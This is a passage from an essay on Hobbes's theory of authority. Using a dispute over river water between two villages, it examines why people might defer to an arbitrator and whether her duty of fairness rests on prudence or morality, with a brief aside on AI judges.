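Hobbes spent the last two of *Leviathan*'s four parts on religious opponents of this kind. He held that force cannot change a belief once it is formed, so he had to argue. According to Lloyd, Hobbes reinterprets scripture in Part III to show that Christians may safely obey whatever civil sovereign they have. On his reading, obedience is even necessary for salvation. In Part IV he tries to keep readers from returning to the contrary doctrines by exposing their unsavoury origins.

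In the earlier example, Hobbes is trying to lower the villager's estimate of the chance that obedience will damn her, which was one in a hundred. If she comes to think it is only one in a thousand, obedience is worth about 2, much better than execution. If he also persuades her that rebellion would damn her, her fear of hell becomes a reason to obey.

This does not require her to give up any value. She can still care more about salvation than about life, because Hobbes is correcting only her belief about how to reach it. But his success depends on what her scripture contains. Lloyd observes that Hobbes attempted nothing similar with the Qur'an, and that nobody can know in advance whether it will support the reading he needs. Hobbes thought that any true scripture must support it, since God's truths cannot conflict. A believer who is certain that God commands resistance can use the same premise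 to conclude that the argument for obedience must be mistaken.

Pride needs a different remedy, because a proud person may have no false belief to correct. A duellist, for example, may know exactly what he is risking. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes says that education, not nature, makes people fit for society, and that many people remain unfit all their lives. Ahrensdorf says the cure must heighten and educate people's fear of death while weakening their love of honour. War does some of this, since people in danger see how little fame is worth to the dead. Families, preachers and universities must do the rest. Lloyd notes that Hobbes recommended *Leviathan* for the university course.

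Can Hobbes claim that his theory depends on no values if the state has to teach people to fear death? His conditional, that anyone who fears violent death has a reason to submit to a sovereign, holds however people acquired that fear. A state that teaches the fear makes the argument apply to more people without assuming that it already applied to them. But Hobbes then can't say that a duellist has a reason to submit before he has learned to fear death.

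Somebody must also decide that schools should teach fear in place of honour. Hobbes would defend this choice as a means to peace, which he openly calls good. He says in *De Cive* that everyone caught in a war easily admits that war is evil and peace good, though they agree on little else. So he relies on a value, but one he thinks his readers already share.

In any case, the schooling comes too late for the two villages. They have no sovereign yet, so nobody has the authority to set a common course of study, and the people who first accept the traveller must do so with the values they already have. Education can only help to keep their children loyal to the arrangement.

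The schools could also deceive people. Lloyd's work on Hobbes began with a remark by John Rawls that a political system at odds with people's interests needs an ideology to remain stable, meaning an illusion about how the system works or a delusion about what their interests are. One could suspect Hobbes's programme of teaching such an ideology. A teacher who shows pupils that an insult is rarely worth a death may help them see their own interests more clearly. But if she only trains them not to notice what they are giving up, their later consent is poor evidence that they had a reason to submit.

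### Means and ends

Suppose a villager does want above all to live and knows she needs a judge to do so. Why *ought* she to accept one? The usual answer appeals to a hypothetical imperative, a requirement that depends on what someone wants, such as "if you want to live, seek peace". Many philosophers find such requirements less puzzling than categorical ones, which apply whatever a person wants. In *Hobbes and Ethical Naturalism* (1992), Hampton argues that the authority of hypothetical imperatives may be just as mysterious.

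Her objection is awkward for Hobbes because he thinks the world contains only bodies in motion. Such a world can include the villager's desire to live and the fact that a judge would help her do so. It is hard to see what else in it would make her *irrational*, and not just unusual, if she refused the judge.

The principle that one should take the means to one's ends is normative, which damages any claim that Hobbes has derived a reason to submit from facts alone. It also makes it harder for a Hobbesian to dismiss moral requirements as mysterious while treating prudence as common sense. But it does little to weaken the argument when addressed to the two villages, because they aren't fighting about that principle. Both already reason from ends to means whenever they dig a channel or post a guard, and neither could plan a harvest without doing so.

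People might well disagree about how much the future counts. Hobbes complains that people greedily prefer a present good to a future one, and he calls this appetite irrational. But reasoning about means and ends does not show that the preference is irrational. A farmer who cares a great deal about this July's harvest and hardly at all about next year's war may be choosing good means to her ends. To criticise her, Hobbes must also assume that she should care about her future as well as her present. This is a principle of prudence, so his argument can still succeed in the prudential sense. But the principle is still a value, and a farmer with dying crops may not share it.

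Hobbes thought that everyone is sometimes "in a quiet mind" and can then easily see what the laws of nature require. He lists fear, along with hope, anger and ambition, among the disturbances that prevent people from seeing this. So the fear that should bring the villagers to a judge may also make it harder for them to understand why they need one.

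## What people give up when they accept a judge

Suppose the villagers accept the traveller as their judge. Under step 4 of Hobbes's argument, her rulings then replace their private judgment on the disputed questions. But villagers who dislike a ruling still have their own opinions of it, and it is hard to see how they could hand those opinions over to anyone.

In two places, Hobbes describes what people give up when they accept a judge. In chapter 5, the parties to a disputed account "set up, for right reason, the reason of some arbitrator", because nature provides no right reason. In chapter 17, when people form a state, they appoint one person or assembly to act for them in matters of common peace and safety, and they submit "their judgments, to his judgment". Hobbes says this is more than consent and calls it a real unity of them all. Readers disagree about how literally to take this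 language.

### A wrong sum

Suppose two merchants dispute an account with three entries, £48, £37 and £27. They ask a neighbour to add it up and promise to accept her total. The right answer is £112, but she swaps two digits and announces £121. The debtor has checked the sum four times and knows she is wrong.

On one reading of Hobbes, which we can call the *balance reading*, the debtor reasons just as he did before the ruling. Only his circumstances have changed, because refusing to pay will now make the creditor angrier. He pays because, on the whole, paying £9 is better for him than a fight. "Right reason" is then only an emphatic way of saying that both merchants will put up with the neighbour's answer.

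On the *replacement reading*, the debtor treats £121 as what he has to pay and does not ask whether peace is worth £9. Gauthier takes this view in *Public Reason* (1995), where he uses the arbitrator passage as his model. *Public reason* in this Hobbesian sense is the judgment that replaces private judgment on shared questions once people have accepted an arbiter. Gauthier constructs it from the reasons of a society's individual members and describes law as its expression. Andrew Cohen explains in *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, that on this account public reason is right because it is final, since there is no independent standard of right reason for it to match.

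In the merchants' case, the ruling is "right because final" only about what the debtor must pay. Hobbes calls arithmetic a certain and infallible art, and no promise can make 112 equal 121. In chapter 15, he distinguishes questions of fact, such as whether someone did a certain thing, from questions of right, such as whether it was against the law, and says an arbitrator should decide both. The arbitrator can get a fact wrong. On a question of right, though, Hobbes describes her task as "defining what is just", which suggests that there is no prior answer for her to miss. A villager who believes in a natural title to water will think a ruling about ownership can be as false as a wrong sum, but can still treat the ruling as final if finality concerns only what the villager must do.

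Gauthier admits in a note that his reading is open to challenge, since someone might take "right reason" as a hyperbolic metaphor and public reason as an unnecessary construction. He offers no direct argument that rational people would find public reason necessary, or even desirable. According to Cohen, he later thought that authorization explains the relationship between sovereign and subject better than right reason does. When people authorize a sovereign, they own its actions as if they had performed them themselves.

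On Gauthier's account, each person also needs private reason to find out what the public reason is. If the traveller awards the downstream village a third of the river, for example, someone still has to decide how much water that is during a flood.

### When a ruling goes badly

Most interpreters have preferred some form of the balance reading. Venezia, in *Lloyd's Orthodoxy*, calls an interpretation "orthodox" if it holds that people obey because their own reasons, weighed together, favour obedience. He puts Hampton, Kavka and Gauthier's earlier books in this group, along with Sharon Lloyd, although she presents her view as a rival to theirs. The Reading covers both a believer who obeys for the sake of salvation and an egoist who obeys for fear of prison, because each obeys on the balance of their own reasons.

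If Venezia is right about Lloyd, Lloyd's version of step 3 gives each villager a reason to obey only as long as the considerations for obeying outweigh those against it, and a bad ruling can reverse that balance.

Suppose the traveller awards the downstream village less water than its people think they deserve. Their harvest is worth 70 with this share and would be worth 90 with the share they consider right, which they could take by opening the sluices at night. A war would leave them with 10, counting the dead as well as the crops. If *q* is the chance that a raid starts a war, raiding is worth 90(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 90 − 80*q*, so complying is better whenever *q* is above 1/4. If the villagers put *q* at 1/2, a raid is worth only 50, and they have a good reason to comply even if they are certain that the ruling is mistaken.

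Suppose her next ruling leaves them with a harvest worth only 40. A raid is still worth 50, so on the balance reading they will raid. They would raid even after the milder ruling if they found a quiet way up the hill that cut *q* to 1/10, because the raid would then be worth 82. On the replacement reading, they comply in both cases. They would resist only if a ruling went beyond what they had handed over, for instance by threatening their lives, which Hobbes thinks nobody can give up the right to resist.

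This difference can matter before any harsh ruling arrives. In the earlier assurance game, with death at −7, a village held back only if it was at least 8/9 (about 89 per cent) sure that its neighbour would too. Suppose the upstream people must decide whether to attack before they hear the next ruling, and they expect two rulings in ten to be harsh enough to provoke their neighbours into a raid. They can then be at most 80 per cent sure that their neighbours will hold back, so they attack first. If they expected only one such ruling in ten, they could be 90 per cent sure, and the peace would just hold.

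Someone who calculates carefully would weigh the loss of her neighbours' trust when deciding whether to raid, and so would comply more often. But this gives her no reason to pass up a raid that nobody will trace to her.

In chapter 17, Hobbes asks why people cannot live together as bees and ants do, without a power to keep them in order. One of his answers is that bees don't find fault with how their common business is run, while a great many people think themselves wiser than the rest and better able to govern, and their competing reforms lead to civil war. If every villager reviews every ruling before deciding whether to follow it, the villages will still have much of the trouble that led them to want a judge. This favours the replacement reading.

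### Command and counsel

Venezia finds further support for that reading in chapter 25, where Hobbes separates command from counsel. A person commands when she tells someone to do something and expects him to need no reason except her will. She counsels when she argues that doing it would benefit him. In Hobbes's examples from scripture, "Kill not" is a command because the reason to obey it is God's will. "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" is counsel because the reason to follow it is the hearer's own treasure in heaven. *Hobbes's Third Jurisprudence* (2020) describes this as a difference in force, since counsel counts in favour of an action while a command settles what to do.

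The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built an account of authority on this passage. In *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, Hart (1997) argues that someone who gives a command wants the hearer to act on it *instead of* deliberating. She wants it to be more than his strongest reason, since he would have to deliberate to find out that it was the strongest. Hart calls reasons meant to replace deliberation *peremptory*, a word that comes from steps in Roman legal procedure that shut off further argument.

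Hart also calls these reasons *content-independent*. A person's reason for closing a window usually has something to do with the window, such as the cold air coming through it. But a commander can order one man to close the sluices and another to mend a road, and intend her order to be a reason in both cases, although the tasks have nothing in common. He thinks promises work the same way.

Threats are secondary in this account. If the hearer does not take the command as peremptory, the commander can threaten him, which gives him a reason to obey that he can weigh against his reasons not to. The traveller has no soldiers, so she cannot threaten the villagers. She depends on their willingness to treat her rulings as final and on their fear of what will happen if they do not.

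Hart says his idea closely resembles what Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, calls an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A villager who has one can still think about who deserves the water, as long as she does not act on her conclusion by opening the sluices. This suits Hobbes's argument better than a ban on deliberating, because villagers can think privately about the river without starting a war.

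Hart observes that people can have very different motives for setting aside their own reasons and following another person's word. Some think the commands serve everyone's interests, some follow a tradition, and others find it too dangerous to calculate each time whether obedience is in their interest. The last motive is prudential, because a villager who has it gives up case-by-case judgments about safety in order to be safer.

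This brings the two readings closer together. The balance reading can explain why she accepts the traveller, and the replacement reading can describe what her acceptance consists of. Gauthier seems to want something similar, since he holds that the authority of law must ultimately rest on citizens' own rationality.

A person who has a reason to accept a judge may still lack a reason to follow a ruling when they would benefit from breaking it. In a later essay that Cohen discusses, Gauthier says that covenants create reasons that cannot be reduced to advantage. Cohen replies that a person who recognises only advantage as a reason may be missing something, but does not seem to be making a mistake in reasoning.

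Cohen also gives a comparison that helps Gauthier. It may be good for someone to enter a relationship in which she would willingly take a bullet for the person she loves, even though taking the bullet would do her no good. Similarly, it may be good for the villagers to become people who keep to rulings they could profitably break. But someone who has not yet become such a person and finds the quiet way up the hill has no prudential reason to turn back.

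### Obeying without believing

The debtor can pay £121 without believing that the neighbour added correctly. This is *practical deference*, which means acting on another's ruling without having to believe it is correct, and the arbitrator passage requires nothing more. Hobbes says in the same chapter that someone who accepts a conclusion on trust, without working through the steps, "does not know anything, but only believeth". The traveller's ruling therefore gives the losing village no knowledge of who owns the water, and the villagers need not even believe that the ruling is correct.

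Hobbes distinguishes action from belief most clearly in chapter 37, on miracles. He says that a private person is always free to believe or disbelieve in her heart the miracles that others report. But when she has to profess her faith publicly, her private reason must submit to the public reason, by which he means the sovereign's judgment. So a subject owes the sovereign obedience in what she does and in what she says publicly, but not in what she thinks.

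This makes the argument much easier for the villages to accept. The upstream people have to open the sluices, but they don't have to agree that need creates a right to water or that their ancestors were thieves.

But Hobbes thinks inward belief can be harmful. In chapter 18, he says people's actions come from their opinions, so a sovereign who wants to govern actions well must also govern opinions. He gives the sovereign the power to decide which doctrines people may teach, who may address crowds, and who examines books before publication. He even argues that a doctrine contrary to peace cannot be true. Yet he also holds that agreement cannot make a wrong sum right, and it is unclear why the danger of stating an answer should affect its truth if agreement does not.

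The traveller has none of these powers. Parents upstream can obey her all their lives and still teach their children that the downstream village is stealing from them. The children may grow up less willing to obey. Practical deference requires little of each person at any one time, but it may be hard to sustain over generations among people who think every ruling wrongs them.

### Wiser judges

The argument so far doesn't require the traveller to know more about water or justice than the villagers do. Many people would find this strange, because the usual reason for deferring to somebody is that she knows better.

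Raz gave the best-known account of that kind of deference in *Authority and Justification* (1985), though his account also covers other cases. By his test, one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she *already has* by following the first's directions than by relying on her own judgment. Suppose a farmer wants to keep her field from flooding, and an engineer understands the river better than she does. She will do better by following the engineer's instructions, even when they seem wrong to her. We can call this *accuracy-based deference*.

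Hobbes's argument supports *peace-based deference*, which depends on whether following the ruling ends the dispute. A judge can end a dispute without knowing anything. One of Hobbes's laws of nature says that when people can neither divide a thing nor use it together, they should draw lots, either for the whole thing or for the first turn with it. Drawing straws doesn't show who deserves a horse, but it can end a quarrel over one if both sides agree to draw.

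The two tests overlap. Raz allows that an authority can help people by coordinating what they do, even if it is no wiser than they are. If both villages care above all about avoiding war, following an accepted judge helps them act on a reason they already have, and even drawing straws passes his test. But a village gains from obeying the traveller only if its neighbour obeys her too, whereas the farmer gains from the engineer's advice whether or not her neighbours follow it.

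Someone's wisdom is not enough to give others a reason to defer to them for the sake of peace either. In chapter 15, Hobbes attacks Aristotle's claim that nature makes wiser people fit to command and others fit to serve. He says that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others to governing themselves. He adds that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight people who distrust their own wisdom.

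Hobbes then gives an argument that would hold even if Aristotle were right. If nature has made people equal, they should acknowledge it. If nature has made them unequal, those who *think* themselves equal will still make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must treat them as equals. A person who demands obedience because she is wiser gives the others a reason to fight her, even if she really is wiser.

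Hobbes values expertise, but as a qualification for giving counsel. Where there are infallible rules, as in building machines and houses, he says that all the experience in the world cannot equal the counsel of someone who has learned the rule. A person still has no obligation to follow that counsel, but if he covenants to follow it, Hobbes says, it takes on the nature of a command. So for Hobbes, the agreement makes the expert's advice binding, and her knowledge only helps to explain why anyone would agree.

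The wiser judge is also hard to recognise. Hobbes thinks the only certain sign that someone has a science is that she can teach it, by demonstrating its truth clearly to another person. An engineer might do this for the flow of the river. But in the dedication to his earlier treatise, *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic*, Hobbes contrasts mathematics, where truth does not conflict with anyone's interests, with subjects that touch people's rights and profits. In those subjects, he says, a man will oppose reason whenever reason is against him. The engineer may convince both villages of how much water the river carries in July and still find that neither will listen to her on how to share it.

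The same holds for an AI system. Suppose one could forecast the river better than any engineer and was also better at moral reasoning, if there is a way to establish that. The villages would have good reason to consult it, but the argument from peace would give them no reason to obey it unless both accepted it as their judge. A much simpler program that both accepted would keep the peace better than a superior one that either rejected. Hobbes was writing about people who claim to be natural rulers, but his argument depends on what the parties will agree to, so it applies equally to a machine that really is superior.

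The villages might accept the AI system *because* they think it wiser. Its reputation for wisdom would then help to make peace, but the peace would depend on that reputation. In the merchants' case, if the debtor agreed to pay only because he trusted his neighbour's arithmetic, he loses his reason to pay as soon as he finds her mistake. He would still have a reason to pay if he had agreed in order to end the quarrel.

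Deferring to a judge for the sake of peace still requires her to have some competence. A judge who awards more water than the river carries has not settled the dispute, because the villages cannot both follow her ruling. In the earlier example, a ruling that left the downstream people with less than 10 would be worse for them than war. *Hobbes's Third Jurisprudence* raises a related doubt, finding that Hobbes has not adequately shown why the sovereign alone should be the authority on public reasons in emergencies that everyone knows about. If both villages can see the sluice wall giving way, for example, a ruling that the wall is sound gives them no reason to stay where they are.

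## Whether the judge's duty of fairness rests on morality

A judge who knows how much water the river carries can still favour one village. Hobbes says she must not, and counts fair judging among his laws of nature. The argument from peace relies on a moral premise if the villages can accept a judge only because they already believe she owes everyone fairness. But if fairness is only a means of keeping the peace, the argument may still succeed as a prudential one.

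Hobbes gives his reasons in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, where six of the laws bear directly on judging.

### Hobbes's rules for judging

The sixteenth law requires people in a dispute to submit it to an arbitrator. Hobbes argues that even people who are entirely willing to keep the other laws will disagree about questions of fact and of right, and that unless they covenant to accept another person's judgment, they are "as farre from Peace as ever". This is a prudential reason for arbitration, since it rests only on what arbitration brings about.

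The fifteenth law, which gives mediators safe conduct, rests even more plainly on prudence. Mediation is a means to peace, and safe conduct is a means to mediation. If the upstream people rob the traveller on her way to the river, the next traveller may not come.

The seventeenth law forbids anyone to judge his own case, and Hobbes gives two reasons for it. The first is that we must presume everyone acts for his own benefit. The second, which would apply even to a perfectly honest man, is that equity allows each party equal benefit. If the upstream headman may judge, the downstream headman may too, and the quarrel goes on. This second reason appeals to the danger of war, but it depends on equity to show that the danger would remain, so it is prudential only to the extent that equity is.

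The eighteenth law excludes a judge who would visibly get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory. Hobbes says such a person has taken a bribe, though an unavoidable one, and that nobody can be obliged to trust him. Suppose the traveller's sister has married into the downstream village. The traveller has done nothing wrong and might rule honestly, but the upstream people will not rely on her, so the dispute remains. This reason is prudential too, because it depends on whether the parties can trust her, not on whether she is guilty of anything.

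Hobbes's eleventh law of nature is equity. Anyone trusted to judge between people must deal equally between them, because otherwise only war can settle their disputes. Hobbes says a partial judge does what she can to deter people from using judges and arbitrators at all. The harm is that others who hear about the ruling will fight over their next dispute instead of going to a judge, and Hobbes does not mention any wrong to the loser.

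Keeping the peace is a good reason for the two villages to want a fair judge, but a weaker reason for the judge to be fair. Suppose the downstream village offers the traveller a horse for ruling in its favour, and she will be three valleys away before any fighting starts. Her safety does not depend on the peace she is putting at risk. The villages could give her a reason to be fair by holding back half her fee until after the harvest, and if she lives by judging, she also has a reputation to protect. Both incentives work only if the bribe is likely to be discovered.

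### Equal terms for people who may be unequal

The remaining law, the ninth, requires everyone to acknowledge others as their equals by nature. Hobbes bases it on his reply to Aristotle that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, whether or not they are right.

This reply contains no premise about human worth. Suppose the river can support harvests worth 160 in total, and a war would leave each village with 10. The upstream people are certain they are better farmers and deserve 100. The downstream people think they are just as good, and will fight rather than take less than 80. The upstream village can therefore have 80 or 10. It should take 80, even if it could prove that it deserved 100.

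This reasoning is useful to Hobbes because even a convinced believer in natural superiority can accept it. He asks the upstream people to *admit* equality in the terms of peace, which they can do without believing in it, much as the debtor could pay £121 without believing the sum was right. The reasoning also repairs the argument for the seventeenth law. The upstream headman needs no principle of equity to see why he cannot judge his own case, because he knows that his neighbours will never let him.

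Hobbes draws a further law from the ninth, that nobody making peace may keep a right he would not be content for everyone else to keep. People must give up some of their natural freedom but keep whatever they cannot live without, and Hobbes's examples include the use of water. So the upstream people may not claim a right to shut off the river while denying their neighbours the same right over them.

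However, the argument protects people only as far as they are able and willing to refuse. It offers little to those too weak to threaten anyone, and it doesn't help those who think too little of themselves. If the downstream villagers had learned over several generations to see themselves as inferior, and would accept 50, the upstream people could offer 50 and have peace. Hobbes's law requires them to acknowledge *everyone* as an equal, but the reason he gives applies only to those who would otherwise fight.

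The downstream people's insistence on 80 is also odd. If they cared only about crops and lives, they would take 60, or even 11, because war would leave them with 10. They refuse because they would rather fight than let their neighbours treat them as lesser people. Hobbes expects this, as his law against showing contempt makes clear. So the upstream village has a prudential reason to offer equal terms only because its neighbours care about equality for more than prudential reasons.

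### What counts as dealing equally

The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld argues that Hobbes's arbitrator depends on widely shared ideas of equality and reciprocity. If so, people who shared no moral ideas could not use such an arbitrator.

A prudential reader can reply that the villages need only make matching demands. Each can insist that nobody treat it as inferior without caring how anyone treats its neighbour. Together, these demands lead to equal terms even if neither village believes in equality as a principle. The traveller can take the villages' pride into account as a fact, like the depth of the river.

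The reply works only if both villages mean the same thing by equal terms. Under Hobbes's twelfth law, people should use in common whatever they cannot divide, without limit if there is plenty, and otherwise in proportion to the number who have a right to it. Suppose 300 people live upstream and 200 downstream, and we apply that proportion to the harvests. The upstream share is three-fifths of 160, or 96, and the downstream share is 64. But the downstream people were ready to fight if they got less than 80, their share if the two villages counted equally. So both sides can sincerely demand equal terms and still go to war over what those terms are.

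Hobbes's stated reason for distributing by headcount is that any other distribution would be unequal and contrary to equity. He does not say that another distribution would be more likely to cause a war, and in this case distributing by headcount would cause one. The rule also assumes that somebody already knows who has a right to the water, which is the question the villages want the traveller to answer.

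Hobbes might leave all this to the traveller, since he thinks an arbitrator defines what is just. He also rejects the traditional view that distributive justice means giving equal benefits to people of equal merit. He says merit is rewarded only as a favour. The traveller may therefore decide whether to count heads or villages, and she need not find out who the better farmers are. If the parties accept practical deference, they can follow her decision without agreeing that it was equal.

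But the villages have to choose her first, and each will want some sign that she is not working for the other. Mayerfeld seems to be right about this. If one village thought that a judge should hear both parties and the other thought that she should hear only the elder headman, neither would recognise the other's candidate as a judge. They need to reject some of the same conduct in a judge, such as taking a horse from one side. This requires much less agreement than deciding who owns the river, and the agreement does not have to be moral. Drivers agree on which side of the road to use without thinking it immoral to use the other, and the villagers may expect a judge to hear both parties simply because every judge in the region does.

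### A duty older than the state

Some of what Hobbes says about the laws of nature is also hard to fit into a purely prudential account. He presents them as dictates of reason, says they bind the conscience even in the state of nature, and calls them eternal. Taylor, in *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* (1938), concludes that Hobbes's ethics is a strict deontology, meaning that people have duties that do not depend on what they stand to gain.

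On this view, Hobbes is answering two questions that readers confuse. The first is why a person ought to be a good citizen, and his answer is that she has promised to be one. The second is what could induce her to be one if knowing her duty is not enough, and here he appeals to fear and self-interest. Hobbes says so much about inducements in *Leviathan* because he wrote it to persuade people to stop fighting. Taylor relies mainly on *De Cive*, which he finds more calmly argued.

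Taylor's best evidence concerns motive. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a man who does everything the law commands, but only from fear of punishment or from vainglory, is still unjust. He also says that someone can break a law that binds the conscience even while doing what it requires, if she believes she is doing the opposite. If the traveller sets out to cheat the upstream village but gets her arithmetic wrong and announces an even division, the peace is as safe as if she had meant to be fair. A prudential reader therefore has little reason to object, but on Taylor's reading the traveller has violated the law of nature.

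Hobbes defines a law as the command of someone with a right to command, and he says that nobody can oblige himself, because he could release himself whenever he liked. Yet the laws of nature, including equity, bind even rulers. Since no human being commands every ruler, Taylor infers that the commander must be God, and that the theory needs "a certain kind of theism" to work. He admits that Hobbes is inconsistent about how people come to know God's command, and that he himself cannot see how God's irresistible power could create a moral duty.

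Howard Warrender developed this position in 1957. On his interpretation, founding a state creates no new kind of obligation, because a sovereign only removes the fears that would have excused people from keeping already valid covenants. He holds that the laws of nature oblige people before there is a sovereign, but only as commands of God. A contribution to the European Hobbes Society's *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan* defends the same view of why these laws oblige.

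Hobbes's text does not settle whether the judge's duty of fairness rests on morality. He admits that the laws of nature are only theorems and not properly laws, but adds that they are properly laws if we consider them as delivered in the word of God. Prudential readers emphasise the first claim, while Warrender's followers emphasise the second. Hobbes elsewhere says that the laws of nature consist in the moral virtues, but according to Rutherford's *Hobbes on Moral Virtue and the Laws of Nature*, most commentators have not understood his doctrine that way. In *Liberty and contractual obligation*, Eggers argues that the deontological interpretation has problems of its own, especially in explaining how a contract creates an obligation.

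A duty that rests on God's command might bind the traveller even if the villages worship different gods, or if one of them worships none. But the villages would then not agree on who gave the command or what it was, so the duty could not give them the common ground that the argument from peace was supposed to provide.

### Blaming others for what one does oneself

A moral reading need not depend on God. Lloyd (2021), in *Interpreting Hobbes's Moral Theory*, points out that Hobbes excuses only children and madmen from the laws of nature, and that he describes unbelief as a rejection of all God's laws except the natural ones. An atheist is therefore bound by them too. Lloyd traces these laws to the rule Hobbes uses to sum them up, which is not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself.

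She treats this rule as a demand for consistency. If I offer a consideration to justify what I do but will not accept it from you when you do the same, then it was never a reason. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever a person wants, she must also want conditions in which she can pursue it.
2. War destroys those conditions, so she demands that other people keep the rules that prevent war, and blames them when they do not.
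3. It is contrary to reason to do what she blames in others.
4. So she must keep the same rules towards those who are willing to keep them too.

The upstream people may not offer the traveller a horse in exchange for her ruling, because they would be outraged if she took one from their neighbours. She may not sell the ruling either, because she would blame a judge who sold one against her.

The first two steps are close to prudence, and the third turns them into a duty. Lloyd makes this change explicit in a passage from an earlier book, quoted in the blog post *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010). She argues that each person has a reason "from narrow prudence" to want others to obey, and therefore a natural duty not to claim an exemption for herself.

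Lloyd thinks prudence alone cannot support this conclusion, because no one person's conduct determines whether there is peace. Every peaceful country contains some ingrates and promise-breakers, and many of them never suffer for it. The objection applies to the traveller with her horse. Hobbes says that a partial judge deters people from using judges, but one crooked ruling in a remote valley will not end arbitration.

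Still, someone can be consistent and unfair. In a review of Lloyd's 2009 book, *Morality in the Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, Smith imagines a lover of chaos who refuses to seek peace and is delighted when everyone else refuses too. She blames nobody for doing what she does. Smith suggests that Lloyd could reply that anyone who acts wants some power to act, so no agent can coherently want the total loss of power that war brings. He does not endorse this reply.

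A more ordinary character raises the same problem for fairness. Suppose a rich upstream headman thinks that every ruling should go to the highest bidder, and would not complain if someone outbid him. He asks for no exemption, so the third step does not count against his view. Hobbes's prudential reason does, because poorer villagers would never bring their disputes to a judge who sold rulings.

Other critics doubt that Hobbes starts from reciprocity. *Reason and Reciprocity in Hobbes's Political Philosophy* (2010) argues that his basic principle is to treat similar cases similarly, and that reciprocity is mainly an effective way to get self-centred people to see their obligations. This principle suits a judge fairly well, since she is not a party to the case. But a judge who always awarded the water to whoever dug first would treat similar cases similarly, and the people downstream would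 still call her biased. *Taking Hobbes at His Word* (2010) instead derives the laws from definitions and explains obligation in terms of assent.

### A biased judge who keeps the peace

The two kinds of reading require different rulings when the fair ruling is not the one most likely to keep the peace. Suppose the downstream people have said they will not accept an even division. The traveller thinks that an even ruling carries a 25 per cent risk of war this year, and that one favouring the downstream people would cut the risk to 5 per cent. The upstream people are timid and would accept such a ruling.

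If equity matters only as a means to peace, a judge facing threats should apparently tilt her ruling to keep the peace. She may not do so on Taylor's reading, because what the law of nature forbids can never become lawful, or on Lloyd's, if she would blame another judge for giving in to threats and ruling unfairly against her.

The prudential reader can answer that the traveller has looked at only one year. Both villages learn from a tilted ruling that threats work, and the upstream people may start making them. Suppose the risk of war in each later year is 5 per cent after an even ruling but 10 per cent after a tilted one. The chance of ten years of unbroken peace is then about 47 per cent (0.75 × 0.95⁹) with the even ruling and about 37 per cent (0.95 × 0.90⁹) with the tilted one. Hobbes gives the same reason for his eleventh law, that partial judgment leads to war.

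But over the first five years the biased ruling does slightly better, at 62 per cent against 61. If the villages were going to move away after that, someone who bases the duty of fairness on prudence would have to recommend the biased judge. Prudence favours fairness only where people expect to need judges again, which they usually but not always do.

Hidden bias is a harder case. Suppose nobody at the river knows about the traveller's sister, and every year the traveller quietly shifts water worth 10 to the downstream village. Both villages think her fair. Her rulings kept the peace by making each village confident that the other would hold back. That confidence depends on what the villagers believe, so the peace is as secure as it would be under an honest judge. Even the eighteenth law seems to allow her to judge, since it excludes a judge whose stake is *apparent*. Both moral readings,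 however, easily condemn her.

A prudential reader can first argue that secrets come out. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone mentions the sister, the chance that it happens within twenty years is about 46 per cent. If it did happen, the upstream people would reopen every ruling the judge had made. Hobbes says in the same chapter that no one can reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for their own safety.

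The villages also have selfish reasons to want real fairness before they know whom a secret bias would favour. Each might gain 10 or lose 10, but for people who live close to hunger the loss would hurt more than the gain would help. So both should insist on arrangements that make bias hard to hide, such as open hearings and stated reasons. (The same worry applies to AI judges, whose biases may be hidden even from the people who built them.)

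None of this gives the traveller a reason to be fair if she is leaving and is sure that nobody will find out. The moral readings can explain why she should be fair even then, which the prudential reading cannot. But the argument from peace is addressed to the villages, and they can have good prudential reasons to accept a judge whose own reasons are moral. Hobbes describes a rare nobleness of courage that makes a person scorn to owe the contentment of his life to fraud or a broken promise. A traveller of that kind would refuse the horse even if nobody could learn of it, and an upstream villager who cares only about his crops should prefer her to one who has to be watched.

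The villagers can benefit from the judge's conscience without sharing it, but they have to recognise it. Lloyd notes that Hobbes thought only God can search hearts, so they will have to assess her by her past rulings and whatever they can find out about her family.

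## Whether an award holds without trust or force

Suppose the villages find a traveller whose past rulings satisfy them both. She rules that the upstream village must open the sluices in spring, and that the downstream village must send labourers to the upstream harvest in return. The upstream village opens the sluices. By August the downstream crops are safe, sending the labourers would leave the downstream village 10 worse off, and nobody in the valley can force it to send them.

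### The Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives the case for breaking covenants to a character he calls the Foole, after the fool in the Psalms who denies God in his heart. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. He asks whether injustice might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who commits it, since everyone has reason to look after his own good. His main example is a gain so large, such as a kingdom, that the winner no longer has to care what others say about him or could do to him.

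Hobbes has to show that breaking the covenant is against a man's interest, because the Foole already grants that it is unjust. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature* he first narrows the question to cases where the other party has already performed, as the upstream people have, or where some power will enforce the covenant. He then argues that an action likely to destroy a man is unreasonable even if luck saves him. Nobody can survive in a state of war without allies, and a man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. They will accept him as an ally, or keep him as one, only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

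This is good advice for the downstream village in most years. If it keeps its labourers at home, the upstream people will presumably shut the sluices next spring, a loss of, say, 30. So it should send them if the chance that it will still need the water is above 1/3. But suppose its people find a spring on their own land, and that chance falls to 1/10. Staying at home now saves 10 and loses only 3 on average. They aren't relying on luck, since they can see the spring. Hobbes's reply has little force against people who no longer need their allies, and those were the people the Foole had in mind.

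Hobbes argues that a man who takes a throne by rebellion teaches others to take it from him in the same way. That is a real risk, though a usurper with a good army might think it worth taking.

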